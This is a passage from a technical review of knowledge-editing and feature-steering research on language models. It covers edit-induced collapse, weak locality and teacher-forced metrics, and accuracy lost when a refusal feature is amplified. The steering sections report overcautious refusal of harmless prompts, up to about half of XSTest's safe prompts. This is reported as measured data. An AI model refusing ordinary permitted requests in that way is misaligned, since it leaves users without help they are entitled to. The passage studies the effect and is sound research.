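On the hard edits, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed in fewer than 60 steps. On the ordinary edits, fine-tuning and MEND also ruined Llama 2, but ROME did it almost no harm. The perplexity threshold of 1,000 is lenient. With MEMIT on the ordinary edits, the model had already lost more than nine tenths of its Natural Questions score at a perplexity of about 100.

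In two cases, the hard edits did not cause a full collapse. MEMIT left GPT-2-XL with a perplexity of 73, largely because only 23 of the 107 edits took effect. Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 269.

Yang and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write new edits on the same pattern and kept the 469 that made GPT-2-XL collapse when they applied each one with ROME. On this dataset, called HardEdit, fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity to 2,109. GPT-2-XL again avoided a full collapse under MEMIT, with perplexity peaking at 545, but only about 1.3% of MEMIT's edits worked.

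### A mismatch in the code

Two groups traced the single-edit collapses to ROME's published code, which didn't match its formula. One was Gupta and colleagues. The other was Yang's group, in a follow-up: Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, reached the same diagnosis independently. The formula uses the average key k* throughout. In two places, the code instead used kᵤ, the key for the prompt with no random opening before it:

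Δ = (v* − Wkᵤ)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀkᵤ)

In the correct formula, the denominator is always positive and can be close to zero only if k* is small. If the formula uses two different keys, the denominator can be close to zero whenever they point in sufficiently different directions. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse, while the numerator was only about twice as large for the edits that caused a collapse. The resulting weight change was several hundred times as large as usual.

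The two keys are similar enough for most edits, but they differ sharply when the subject is the first token of the prompt, which explains why short names at the start were so damaging. The first token can't attend to any earlier one, and its activations in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J differ greatly from those of later tokens. A random opening moves the subject to a later position, so k* resembles an ordinary key but kᵤ doesn't. Llama 2 avoids this problem because its tokenizer puts a special marker before every text. When the researchers removed the marker, Llama 2 collapsed on such subjects too. They didn't find out why names ending in a period caused Llama 2's 21 other collapses, but the same edits did no comparable harm to GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B.

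The repair is to use k* everywhere, as the formula requires. In the follow-up by Yang and colleagues, this reduced the highest perplexity among GPT-2-XL's collapse cases from 26,085 to 71. But the edits worked in only 5% of those cases for GPT-2-XL, 31% for GPT-J and 19% for Llama 2. They often failed because the edit changes the value for k*, while a prompt that begins with the subject still produces kᵤ. Putting random text before the prompt when using the model raised the success rate to 100% for GPT-2-XL and GPT-J and 91% for Llama 2. The models still gave the new answer to paraphrased prompts only 17% to 33% of the time.

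Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J and found that 98% were reliable with the corrected code, compared with 62% with the original. With the corrected code, the model also maintained its performance on four language tasks for much longer, though it still got gradually worse. It passed 60% of the neighborhood tests after the 5,000 edits, compared with 81% when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model.

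### Locality as a change in the whole distribution

A year before these collapses were discovered, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that the usual locality test was too easy, and proposed two changes. The first puts the new fact in front of each neighborhood prompt, because mentioning the edited subject tends to bring out unwanted associations. For example, after an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a smaller GPT-2 also gave Rome as Obama's birthplace when the word "Louvre" appeared earlier in the prompt. The second change replaces the comparison between two answers with KL divergence, which also detects shifts toward related words such as "Vatican".

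Putting the new fact in front of the prompt lowered the unedited GPT-2-XL's pass rate on the neighborhood tests from 78% to 52%, so the longer prompt is harder even without an edit. After a ROME edit, the pass rate fell much further, from 76% to 14%, and the KL divergence rose 22-fold. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) confirms the problem in GPT-J. When the edited subject appeared in the text, the model wrongly gave the new answer in more than half of the tests.

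Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues averaged over many edits and weren't looking for collapses. But a model whose perplexity has risen ninetyfold must make very different predictions on most texts, so measuring KL divergence on a few neighborhood prompts would very probably have revealed the damage from the Motion edit.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive these scores are. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B at once, and varied the weight MEMIT gives to preserving other knowledge over a 10,000-fold range. As this weight fell, KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552 nats and the share of prompts with the same most likely next token fell from 95% to 74%, but the score from the usual comparison between two answers stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%.

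They also compared ten editing methods. After edits with one, RLEdit, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 2.6% of the unrelated prompts, but the model still passed 49% of the two-answer tests, about what random guessing would give.

Requiring the exact expected answer is stricter, but even the unedited Llama 3 scored only 21% on that version, often because it phrased a correct answer differently or had never learned the fact. KL divergence avoids this problem by comparing the edited model's outputs with the original's instead of with an answer key.

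### Thousands of edits with newer methods

The corrected code removed most collapses after one edit, but many newer methods still ruin a model after hundreds or thousands. In Anand's experiments, three of five combinations of model and method fell to about chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, and MEMIT and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral 7B. The edits still succeeded every time, and locality looked normal. Anand used the methods' published settings but computed the key statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have made those two less stable.

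Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 consecutive single edits to Llama 3 8B, although MEMIT could make 10,000 edits at once without ruining the model. They attribute this to the weights growing at different rates. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, it can change the weights by up to a fixed amount, so the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the method also protects earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the limit on the t-th change shrinks like 1/t, so the limit on the total grows only logarithmically.

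Their remedy is to recalculate all the edits jointly from the original weights W₀ every time a new one arrives:

Wₜ = W₀ + (Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ)(λC + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Here rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ is the change that edit i needs, and λ sets how strongly the method protects existing knowledge. The size of the total change then has a fixed upper limit. These limits assume that the keys and the required changes don't grow, but they do grow when a model is close to collapse.

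On Qwen3-8B, MMLU accuracy was 72.5% after 1,000 CounterFact edits with this method and 70.5% after 10,000. Locality, measured strictly by whether the model gives the expected answer, fell from 11.3% to 8.8%. As with the Vanderbilt edit, the model kept most of its general ability even though one score seemed to show severe damage.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, split the MLP weight matrices of Llama 3 8B into components ordered by how strongly each amplifies its input. Random changes to the strongest components did far more harm than changes of the same size to the weakest. During 2,000 MEMIT edits in rounds of 100, performance held up for about ten rounds, then fell quickly as the strongest directions rotated. By round 20, some were almost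 at right angles to their original positions. The researchers propose a repair, REVIVE, which removes the part of each update that involves the strongest directions. In their tests, it preserved much more of the models' abilities, with up to 20,000 edits.

Several other papers report that their methods also largely preserve a model's performance through thousands of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that its edited model scored close to the unedited model on most tasks, including MMLU, after 10,000 edits, while most competing methods declined sharply after 5,000. *EngramEdit* (2026), which changes stored vectors for short word sequences instead of MLP weights, kept over 96% of the original average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits.

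Inserting longer passages of text seems harder. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two competing methods reduced accuracy on three classification tasks to near zero after 100 such edits to Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing between two labels would score around 50%, so the edited models had probably stopped giving usable answers. ManiEdit kept accuracy within one or two points of the original through 500 edits.

Most of these endurance tests rely on short classification or multiple-choice tasks, so they could miss the loss of other skills. *Moir* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a long series of MEMIT edits reduced a model's success on math problems to zero. In others it cites, editing code models cut the share of their programs that were syntactically valid by up to 86 percentage points. Locality tests wouldn't reveal either loss, because their questions cover the same kind of facts as the edits.

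## Edited models tested in free generation

In most of the tests behind the last section's editing scores, the experimenters supply both a prompt and an answer and read off the model's probabilities, rather than having the model write an answer. People who use an edited model get text it writes by itself, which can be much worse than those scores indicate.

### Teacher forcing and autoregressive decoding

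In teacher forcing, the tester gives the model a question x together with the correct answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, and checks which token the model finds most likely at each position in the answer. Each prediction follows the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model predicted for them. In autoregressive decoding, which is how chatbots write, the model continues from its own output:

teacher forcing: ŷₜ = most likely token given x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁

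autoregressive decoding: ŷₜ = most likely token given x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart" when asked who composed a piece, and each name is one token. The edited model wrongly starts with "Ludwig". Under teacher forcing, the tester replaces "Ludwig" with "Wolfgang" before the model predicts the next token. The model then predicts "Amadeus" and "Mozart" and scores two out of three. It could do this even if it had learned nothing from the edit, because those names nearly always follow "Wolfgang". Under autoregressive decoding, the model continues from its own first token, writes "Ludwig van Beethoven" and scores zero.

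The gap between accuracy under teacher forcing and accuracy in free generation grows with the length of the answer. If a model has a 95% chance of predicting each token correctly when all the earlier ones are correct, it scores 95% on average under teacher forcing. But it writes a complete 20-token answer correctly only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time.

Next-token loss, perplexity and the KL divergences in the earlier cases also use teacher forcing, because they are all computed on supplied text. In the Mozart example, the low probability of "Wolfgang" raises the loss at one token, but the loss doesn't include the two further errors that follow when the model writes freely.

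### Edit success under two evaluations

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for edit success. The same group had discovered the collapses after a single edit. They built a dataset called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing collections, which include real Google searches and trivia. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered incorrectly before editing, and made each edit to a fresh copy of the model.

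They edited Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with up to six methods: MEND, MEMIT, the corrected version of ROME, FT-M, GRACE and WISE. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. GRACE stores edits in a separate codebook and leaves the weights unchanged. WISE keeps edited knowledge in a side memory and routes questions to it.

The usual evaluation gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, stops at the length of the correct answer and measures the share of tokens that match. The new evaluation puts an instruction before the question and lets the model write until it produces a normal stopping signal. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then judges whether the reply is correct.

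Average edit success fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. It also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so little of the drop comes from QAEdit's new questions. GRACE's success rate fell the most, from at least 98% to less than 4% on every dataset and model.

Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 of the QAEdit questions to find out which of the changes mattered most. The table shows their results, with each column adding one change to the previous one.

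| Method | Usual evaluation | Instruction added | Autoregressive decoding | Judged by GPT-4o-mini | Natural stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

Switching to autoregressive decoding lowered success by 8 to 38 percentage points when an instruction came before the question. Without the instruction, success fell by 14 points for WISE and by less than 4 points for the other methods. The question alone is the prompt used for the edit, so the edited model usually gets the first token right and avoids an early error that could affect later tokens.

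Letting the model decide when to stop hurt most methods even more. Many models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Teacher forcing hides this because it limits the output to the length of the correct answer.

Some of this drop depends on the grading rules, since the judge is instructed to mark a correct answer as incorrect if the model repeats it, even though a model that can't stop has still learned the fact. The experiment also doesn't include a figure for how often the unedited Llama 3 runs on in the same way, so it's hard to tell how much of the problem the edits caused.

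### From success to cost

These results mainly concern whether edits work rather than how much they damage the model. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but it almost never produced the new answer in free generation, and an edit that has no effect also does no damage.

The results still matter for measuring the side effects of editing, because locality tests often use the same teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues measured locality under both the usual evaluation and the new one after 1,000 consecutive QAEdit edits. With WISE on Llama 3 8B, locality was 74.3% under the usual evaluation and 10.4% under the new one. With FT-M, the only method that still produced a substantial share of the new answers, it was 12.7% and 0.4%. Someone using the usual test would conclude that WISE had preserved most unrelated answers, although the model had lost nearly all of them in normal use.

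These locality figures reflect all the changes to the evaluation at once, so they don't isolate the effect of teacher forcing. Free generation also doesn't always reveal more damage. After single CounterFact edits to Llama 2 with WISE, locality was 95.8% under the new evaluation and 83.0% under the old one.

### Locality without an answer key

Liu and colleagues (2026), who ran the test of MEMIT's protection setting described in the last section, identify deeper problems with locality scores. The answer key may not match the unedited model's own answers, in content or in wording. Under teacher forcing, the model may also complete an answer it wouldn't have produced on its own, because "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation of "Massachusetts" whatever the question was. A right-or-wrong score also doesn't measure how far the model's predictions have moved.

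To see how common these problems are, Liu and colleagues had the unedited Llama 3 8B answer 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions. A judge model rated only about 33% of its answers as agreeing with the key. Even among those, only 0.5% passed the strict test, which requires every token of the key's answer to be the model's top prediction. Under teacher forcing, the share of matching tokens was 40.6% on the questions the model had answered correctly and 37.6% on the rest. Because this share differs by only three points between known and unknown facts, it is a poor measure of whether an edit has destroyed knowledge.

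Their MEMIT test gave a stranger result on zsRE than on CounterFact. As they weakened the protection of other knowledge, KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.046 to 1.032 nats, and the share of unrelated questions on which the two models had the same most likely next token fell from 82.6% to 29.4%. Yet the teacher-forced score rose from 39.4% to 42.9%, above the unedited model's 38.5%. The edits may have taught the model to answer in the short form used in the answer key, which would raise its score without preserving any knowledge.

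Besides KL divergence, they propose measuring the overlap between the original and edited models' k most likely tokens at the point where the answer begins:

overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / k

With k = 1, this is the share of questions whose top prediction stays the same. With larger k, it also reflects changes among less likely tokens.

Liu and colleagues then ranked ten editing methods on CounterFact and zsRE. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.97 for top-token overlap and 0.75 for KL divergence, but only 0.28 for strict matching and −0.09 for the more lenient scores, which compare two answers on CounterFact and count matching tokens on zsRE. The old scores can therefore rank methods differently on the two datasets. They also make AlphaEdit look about as safe as MEMIT on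 CounterFact (87.2% against 87.7%), although AlphaEdit changed the model's predictions more (0.63 nats against 0.43).

This is a better test of how much an edit has changed the model, but it examines only the first token of the answer, avoiding teacher forcing by stopping before the model has written anything. A model that starts its answer correctly and then repeats it endlessly could get a perfect score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture longer-range effects in generated text, so it complements free generation but can't replace it.

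### General abilities as edits accumulate

Locality concerns individual unrelated facts. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested broader abilities as they added edits to a model one by one. Their benchmarks included MMLU, GSM8K (math problems), BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), and CommonsenseQA (five-choice questions on everyday reasoning). The table shows some of their results for the base Llama 2 7B model. PMET, one of the editing methods in the table, is related to MEMIT.

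| Method | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.9% | 14.4% | 40.0% | 59.2% |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2% | 14.9% | 38.2% | 56.3% |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0% | 4.2% | 28.4% | 20.3% |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 50 | 45.7% | 15.1% | 39.3% | 59.1% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| MEMIT | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PMET | 1,000 | 45.7% | 13.2% | 39.2% | 58.2% |

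Li and colleagues conclude that editing affects different abilities about equally. The table supports this for a model that has collapsed, but not for one that is beginning to fail. After 100 MEMIT edits, the model had lost almost a third of its GSM8K score but only 1.6 points on MMLU. After 50 ROME edits, by contrast, the model was close to guessing on MMLU and CommonsenseQA but could still solve some math problems.

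The zeros on multiple-choice tests mean the model had stopped giving usable answers. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested responded to any input with an empty string or random characters.

An edited model can still write fluently after it has stopped reasoning correctly. One GSM8K problem describes a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second and 30% fewer in the third. The correct total is 366. After 50 ROME edits, Llama 2 wrote a readable solution that ended with "The answer is 9". After 100, it no longer produced a readable answer. After 50 MEMIT edits, it worked out the third month correctly but left the first month out of the total and answered 306.

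A few dozen edits also lowered scores on tests of truthfulness and toxic language, but with many methods these scores rose again at 100 edits. Li and colleagues suspect this was because the models had broken down, so better safety scores may be another sign of damage.

Their ranking of methods conflicts with the Llama 2 results in the last section, where about a hundred ordinary ROME edits did almost no harm and MEND ruined the model. Here, ROME ruined the model, while MEND left its benchmark scores nearly unchanged after 1,000 edits. Li and colleagues warn that performance depends heavily on each method's settings, which may explain the disagreement. The benchmark scores also don't measure whether MEND's edits still worked, so a method that changes very little would look safe even if its edits failed.

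With more recent methods, models can take many more edits before their performance collapses. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports scores on GLUE-style tasks, short language tests such as recognizing paraphrases. With MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods, these scores dropped to near zero within about 4,000 edits. With the paper's new method, most scores stayed stable through all 20,877 edits, although paraphrase recognition declined noticeably.

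In Liu and colleagues' work on sequential editing, the method that recalculates all edits jointly also preserved most scores on Qwen3-8B. As the number of CounterFact edits rose from 1,000 to 10,000, accuracy at classifying sentiment fell from 83.0% to 81.5%, and accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 83.5% to 80.5%. Edit success fell from 98.8% to 91.3%. But Liu and colleagues counted an edit as successful when the new answer had the highest probability, so the test doesn't show whether the model would write it.

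Anand's test with misleading documents requires written answers, and it shows how much these short tests can miss. The 1,000 MEMIT edits that lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU score by only two points reduced its accuracy on Anand's test from 59.2% to 45.4%. With AlphaEdit, which had reduced the MMLU score to chance, accuracy fell to 2.9%.

### Reporting success and ability together

A method can achieve almost perfect edit success and still seriously harm the model. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning on 1,000 zsRE facts in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. Earlier editing methods trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next. With Llama 3 8B and FT-M, this left success at 51% for the earliest fifth of the facts and 96% for the latest fifth. Training on all the facts in repeated passes, as in ordinary fine-tuning, raised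 overall success from 75.3% to 99.7%.

The model's average score on general tasks also improved, but only from 28.3% to 39.3%. Another method, which changed almost none of the facts, left the score at about 57%, so the unedited score was probably close to that. FT-M therefore taught the model nearly every fact but lowered its general score by roughly a third. Larger training batches and a better choice of which weights to train reduced the damage. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, handled 100,000 edits, and also worked on a 72-billion-parameter model, without sacrificing general capabilities.

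Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report edit success under both teacher forcing and autoregressive decoding, along with scores on general benchmarks. They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GLIME, which is their own method, and six other methods. Among the benchmarks, ARC and MathQA are multiple choice, while SQuAD 2.0 and IFEval require the model to write. IFEval checks whether the model follows instructions such as a required format.

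| Method | Success, teacher forcing | Success, autoregressive | ARC | MathQA | SQuAD 2.0 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.2% | 39.0% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| MEMIT | 4.4% | 1.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 31.0% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 39.0% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| WISE | 47.9% | 19.3% | 77.8% | 39.4% | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% | 77.2% | 40.4% | 65.4% | 48.1% |
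| GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% | 77.2% | 41.2% | 59.6% | 48.6% |

WISE is the clearest case of damage that multiple-choice tests miss. It left the model's ARC and MathQA scores almost unchanged but lowered its SQuAD score by about three quarters and its IFEval score by more than half. AlphaEdit and GLIME have similar benchmark scores and similar edit success under teacher forcing, but GLIME's edits work much more often under autoregressive decoding.

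GLIME trains on each new fact together with a few earlier ones and with pairs of better and worse replies to unrelated prompts. It also removes the part of each weight change that would interfere with earlier edits. Even when edits succeed in free generation, the model can do much worse on other measures. When Jung and colleagues left out the paired replies, edit success barely changed (82.6% against 83.0%), but locality fell from 37.9% to 18.7%, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%.

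GLIME doesn't solve the problem everywhere. On zsRE, its edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 94.8% of the time under teacher forcing but only 41.7% under autoregressive decoding.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, also test edits in free generation, with and without an instruction-style context. They warn that an editor can do well on the usual success score while quietly damaging the model. Their method therefore limits the damage explicitly. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the edited ones, the method makes the edit while aiming to keep

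(θ − θ₀)ᵀ G (θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

The matrix G measures how sensitive the model's predictions on a set of reference texts are to weight changes in each direction, much like the sensitivities in the formula for errors in GPT-2 small. The editor removes the part of each update that lies in the most sensitive directions. It can calculate these directions once and reuse them, so 3,000 edits take about six minutes on one graphics processor.

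With CrispEdit, edit success was high and general ability fell by less than 1% on average. The benchmarks for Llama 3 8B included MMLU, as well as GSM8K and IFEval, which require written answers. The reference loss that defines G uses supplied text, so a constraint based on teacher forcing can help preserve free generation if that text is varied enough. The drop on any one benchmark could still be larger than the average.

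## Phi-3 Mini and Llama: accuracy lost when features are amplified

Steering is attractive for safety because a company could make a chatbot more cautious without changing its weights, and the steering can be switched off again. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* by amplifying a feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. The model refused more harmful requests, but it also got much worse at mathematics and at exam questions unrelated to safety.

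### A refusal feature held at a high value

The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with 24,576 features, 32 of them active per token. To find a refusal feature, they asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then fixed each feature at a strength of 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts, some safe and some unsafe. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, so they used it in their main experiments.

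To steer, they set the feature to a fixed strength and added the SAE's error term back, so reconstruction error can't explain any loss of accuracy. Even without the error term, reconstruction error would have explained little, since splicing in the plain reconstruction without steering lowered MMLU accuracy only from 68.8% to 66.5% and raised GSM8K accuracy from 82.5% to 85.7%.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wild Guard and XSTest contain harmless prompts that a model should answer, and XSTest's often include alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. In the table's last column, the researchers gave the model a written instruction to consider safety instead of steering it.

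| Measure | No steering | Fixed at 10 | Fixed at 12 | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |

At a value of 10, the model lost almost a quarter of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, and at 12 it lost three quarters. Raising the value from 10 to 12 more than tripled the losses on both MMLU and GSM8K, so the loss measured at one strength is a poor guide to the loss at a slightly higher one.

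The written instruction barely reduced accuracy, but it made the model refuse more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts, more than either steering value did. Benchmark accuracy alone would not have shown this side effect.

### Refusals, the letter C and philosophy

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers and found none, so refusals don't appear to explain the lost accuracy. With the feature at 12, accuracy fell in every MMLU subject, not just those that might sound dangerous. The losses ranged from 5 points in college mathematics to 54 points in high school world history.

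The unsteered model scored only 35% on college mathematics, so its score there couldn't fall far before reaching the level of guessing. After steering, it scored 30% on college mathematics and 27% on world history, both close to guessing. The larger drop in world history therefore doesn't mean the feature has more to do with history than with mathematics. Accuracy didn't fall that low in every subject, and the steered model still answered half the anatomy questions correctly.

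The steered model also chose answer C far more often than the other letters, although the correct answers were spread almost evenly. A model that always answers C scores about 25% whatever it knows, so part of the MMLU loss may come from a bias toward C rather than from lost knowledge. Asking each question with its options in several orders would help separate the two. But the model also lost more than half its score on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice, so this bias can't explain all of the lost accuracy.

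To find out whether the accuracy loss was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues amplified another feature from the same list of 52, one that made Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. The model then brought up Immanuel Kant when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, and it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying this feature could reduce benchmark accuracy more than amplifying the refusal feature.

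The abstract of the 2025 version of *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general capabilities. But the philosophy experiment is evidence against refusal having a special role, and the researchers conclude from it that the problem lies with feature steering more broadly.

The accuracy loss still depends on which feature they amplify. All the feature directions in this SAE have the same length, so fixing any normally inactive feature at 12 moves the activation equally far. When O'Brien and colleagues fixed another refusal feature, 20528, at 12, the model scored 57.5% on MMLU and 76.9% on GSM8K, compared with 36.0% and 35.6% for feature 22373. As with the reconstruction errors in GPT-2 small, two changes of the same size did very different amounts of damage. Amplifying a random direction of the same length would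 be a useful further control, because it would show how much accuracy the model loses just from having its activations moved that far.

Two features can also have similar effects on MMLU accuracy but different effects on GSM8K accuracy. MMLU accuracy was 57.5% with feature 20528 at 12 and 58.6% with feature 22373 at 10, but GSM8K accuracy was about seven points higher with feature 20528.

In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the strength of feature 22373 instead of setting it to a fixed value. Multiplying it by 100 had little effect on accuracy, but multiplying it by 500 reduced MMLU accuracy to 1.8%. This is far below what guessing would score, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answer letters. Since multiplying zero would change nothing, the SAE must have detected at least a trace of the feature in ordinary exam questions.

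### Llama 3.1 8B: mathematics fails first

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again at the sixth layer, and found two refusal features, which they tested at a range of values. The table shows some of their results for feature 28305, which preserved benchmark accuracy better than the other feature at similar gains in safety.

| Fixed value | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard |
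|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% | 3.1% |
| 1.0 | 66.8% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 5.4% |
| 2.0 | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% | 8.5% |
| 2.5 | 59.1% | 64.6% | 60.7% | 11.9% |
| 3.0 | 53.1% | 60.3% | 7.1% | 16.2% |
| 4.0 | 40.0% | 53.5% | 0.4% | 25.0% |

Raising the value from 2.0 to 3.0 lowered MMLU accuracy by 10 points and GSM8K accuracy by almost 70. Someone who checked only MMLU at 3.0 would find the model somewhat weaker and miss that it could hardly solve math problems any more. GSM8K accuracy probably fell further because errors build up over a long written solution, while an MMLU answer is a single letter.

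The order in which scores collapse varies by feature. With Llama's other refusal feature at 3.0, MMLU was still 57.6%, but TruthfulQA had already dropped to 24.0%.

For feature 28305 at 2.5, the paper's summary table lists refusals of XSTest's safe prompts as 60.65%, but the full results give 8.00%, the same as without steering. The GSM8K score in that row of the summary table is also 60.65%, so the refusal figure is probably a copying error.

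### Fourteen styles and a commercial tool

The refusal experiments use features that the researchers picked by hand. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tests Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that picks features automatically. The user describes a behavior. Auto Steer then generates examples with and without that behavior, finds SAE features that distinguish them, optimizes a value for each feature, and returns a short list of features to change.

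Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 styles, including humorous, concise, empathetic and misleading, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, writing out their reasoning before each answer. The researchers compared Auto Steer with asking for the style in the prompt, with using both methods, and with using neither. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the requested style and how coherent it was.

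| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, question alone | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, question alone | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
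| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer affected style more strongly than prompting did, but its accuracy was 20 points lower on the smaller model and 13.5 points lower on the larger one. Combining the two methods improved accuracy and coherence over Auto Steer alone, but both were still well below their levels with prompting alone.

Accuracy varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. With Auto Steer, Llama 8B scored about 61% when the style was concise, diplomatic or persuasive, 32% when it was humorous, and 25% when it was educational. Llama 70B did worst with the motivational style, at 36%. Some of the styles that reduced accuracy less, such as diplomatic, are close to how a model normally answers an exam question, so there was little to change. But a conflict between style and task doesn't explain the low score for the educational style, since an accessible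 explanation should suit an exam question well.

Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the way steering intervenes in the activations, because prompting for the same styles didn't reduce accuracy. This comparison gives their explanation only limited support, since prompting also changed the style much less. On Llama 70B it raised the style score by 0.02, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer, and an instruction that hardly affects a reply is unlikely to make it less accurate. A fairer comparison would hold the behavioral effect equal, as in the next section. They also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. Given how much accuracy Phi-3 Mini regained when the value fell from 12 to 10, a lower setting might have kept part of the effect while losing much less accuracy.

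Sprejer and colleagues required the models to mark their answer with a tag and counted a reply without a valid tag as wrong, so their accuracy figures combine wrong answers with missing or invalid tags. A user would have little use for such a reply, so the failure matters, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the knowledge or couldn't reason. The paper also doesn't say whether Auto Steer adds the SAE's error term back. If it doesn't, some of the lost accuracy could come from the SAE's reconstruction error, which O'Brien and colleagues had ruled out in their own experiments.

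The set of questions is also small. A score of 66% on 171 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and repeating the same questions for 14 styles doesn't make them more representative of MMLU. Chance could explain differences of a few points between individual styles, but not the overall gaps between Auto Steer and prompting.

### Coherence as a stand-in for accuracy

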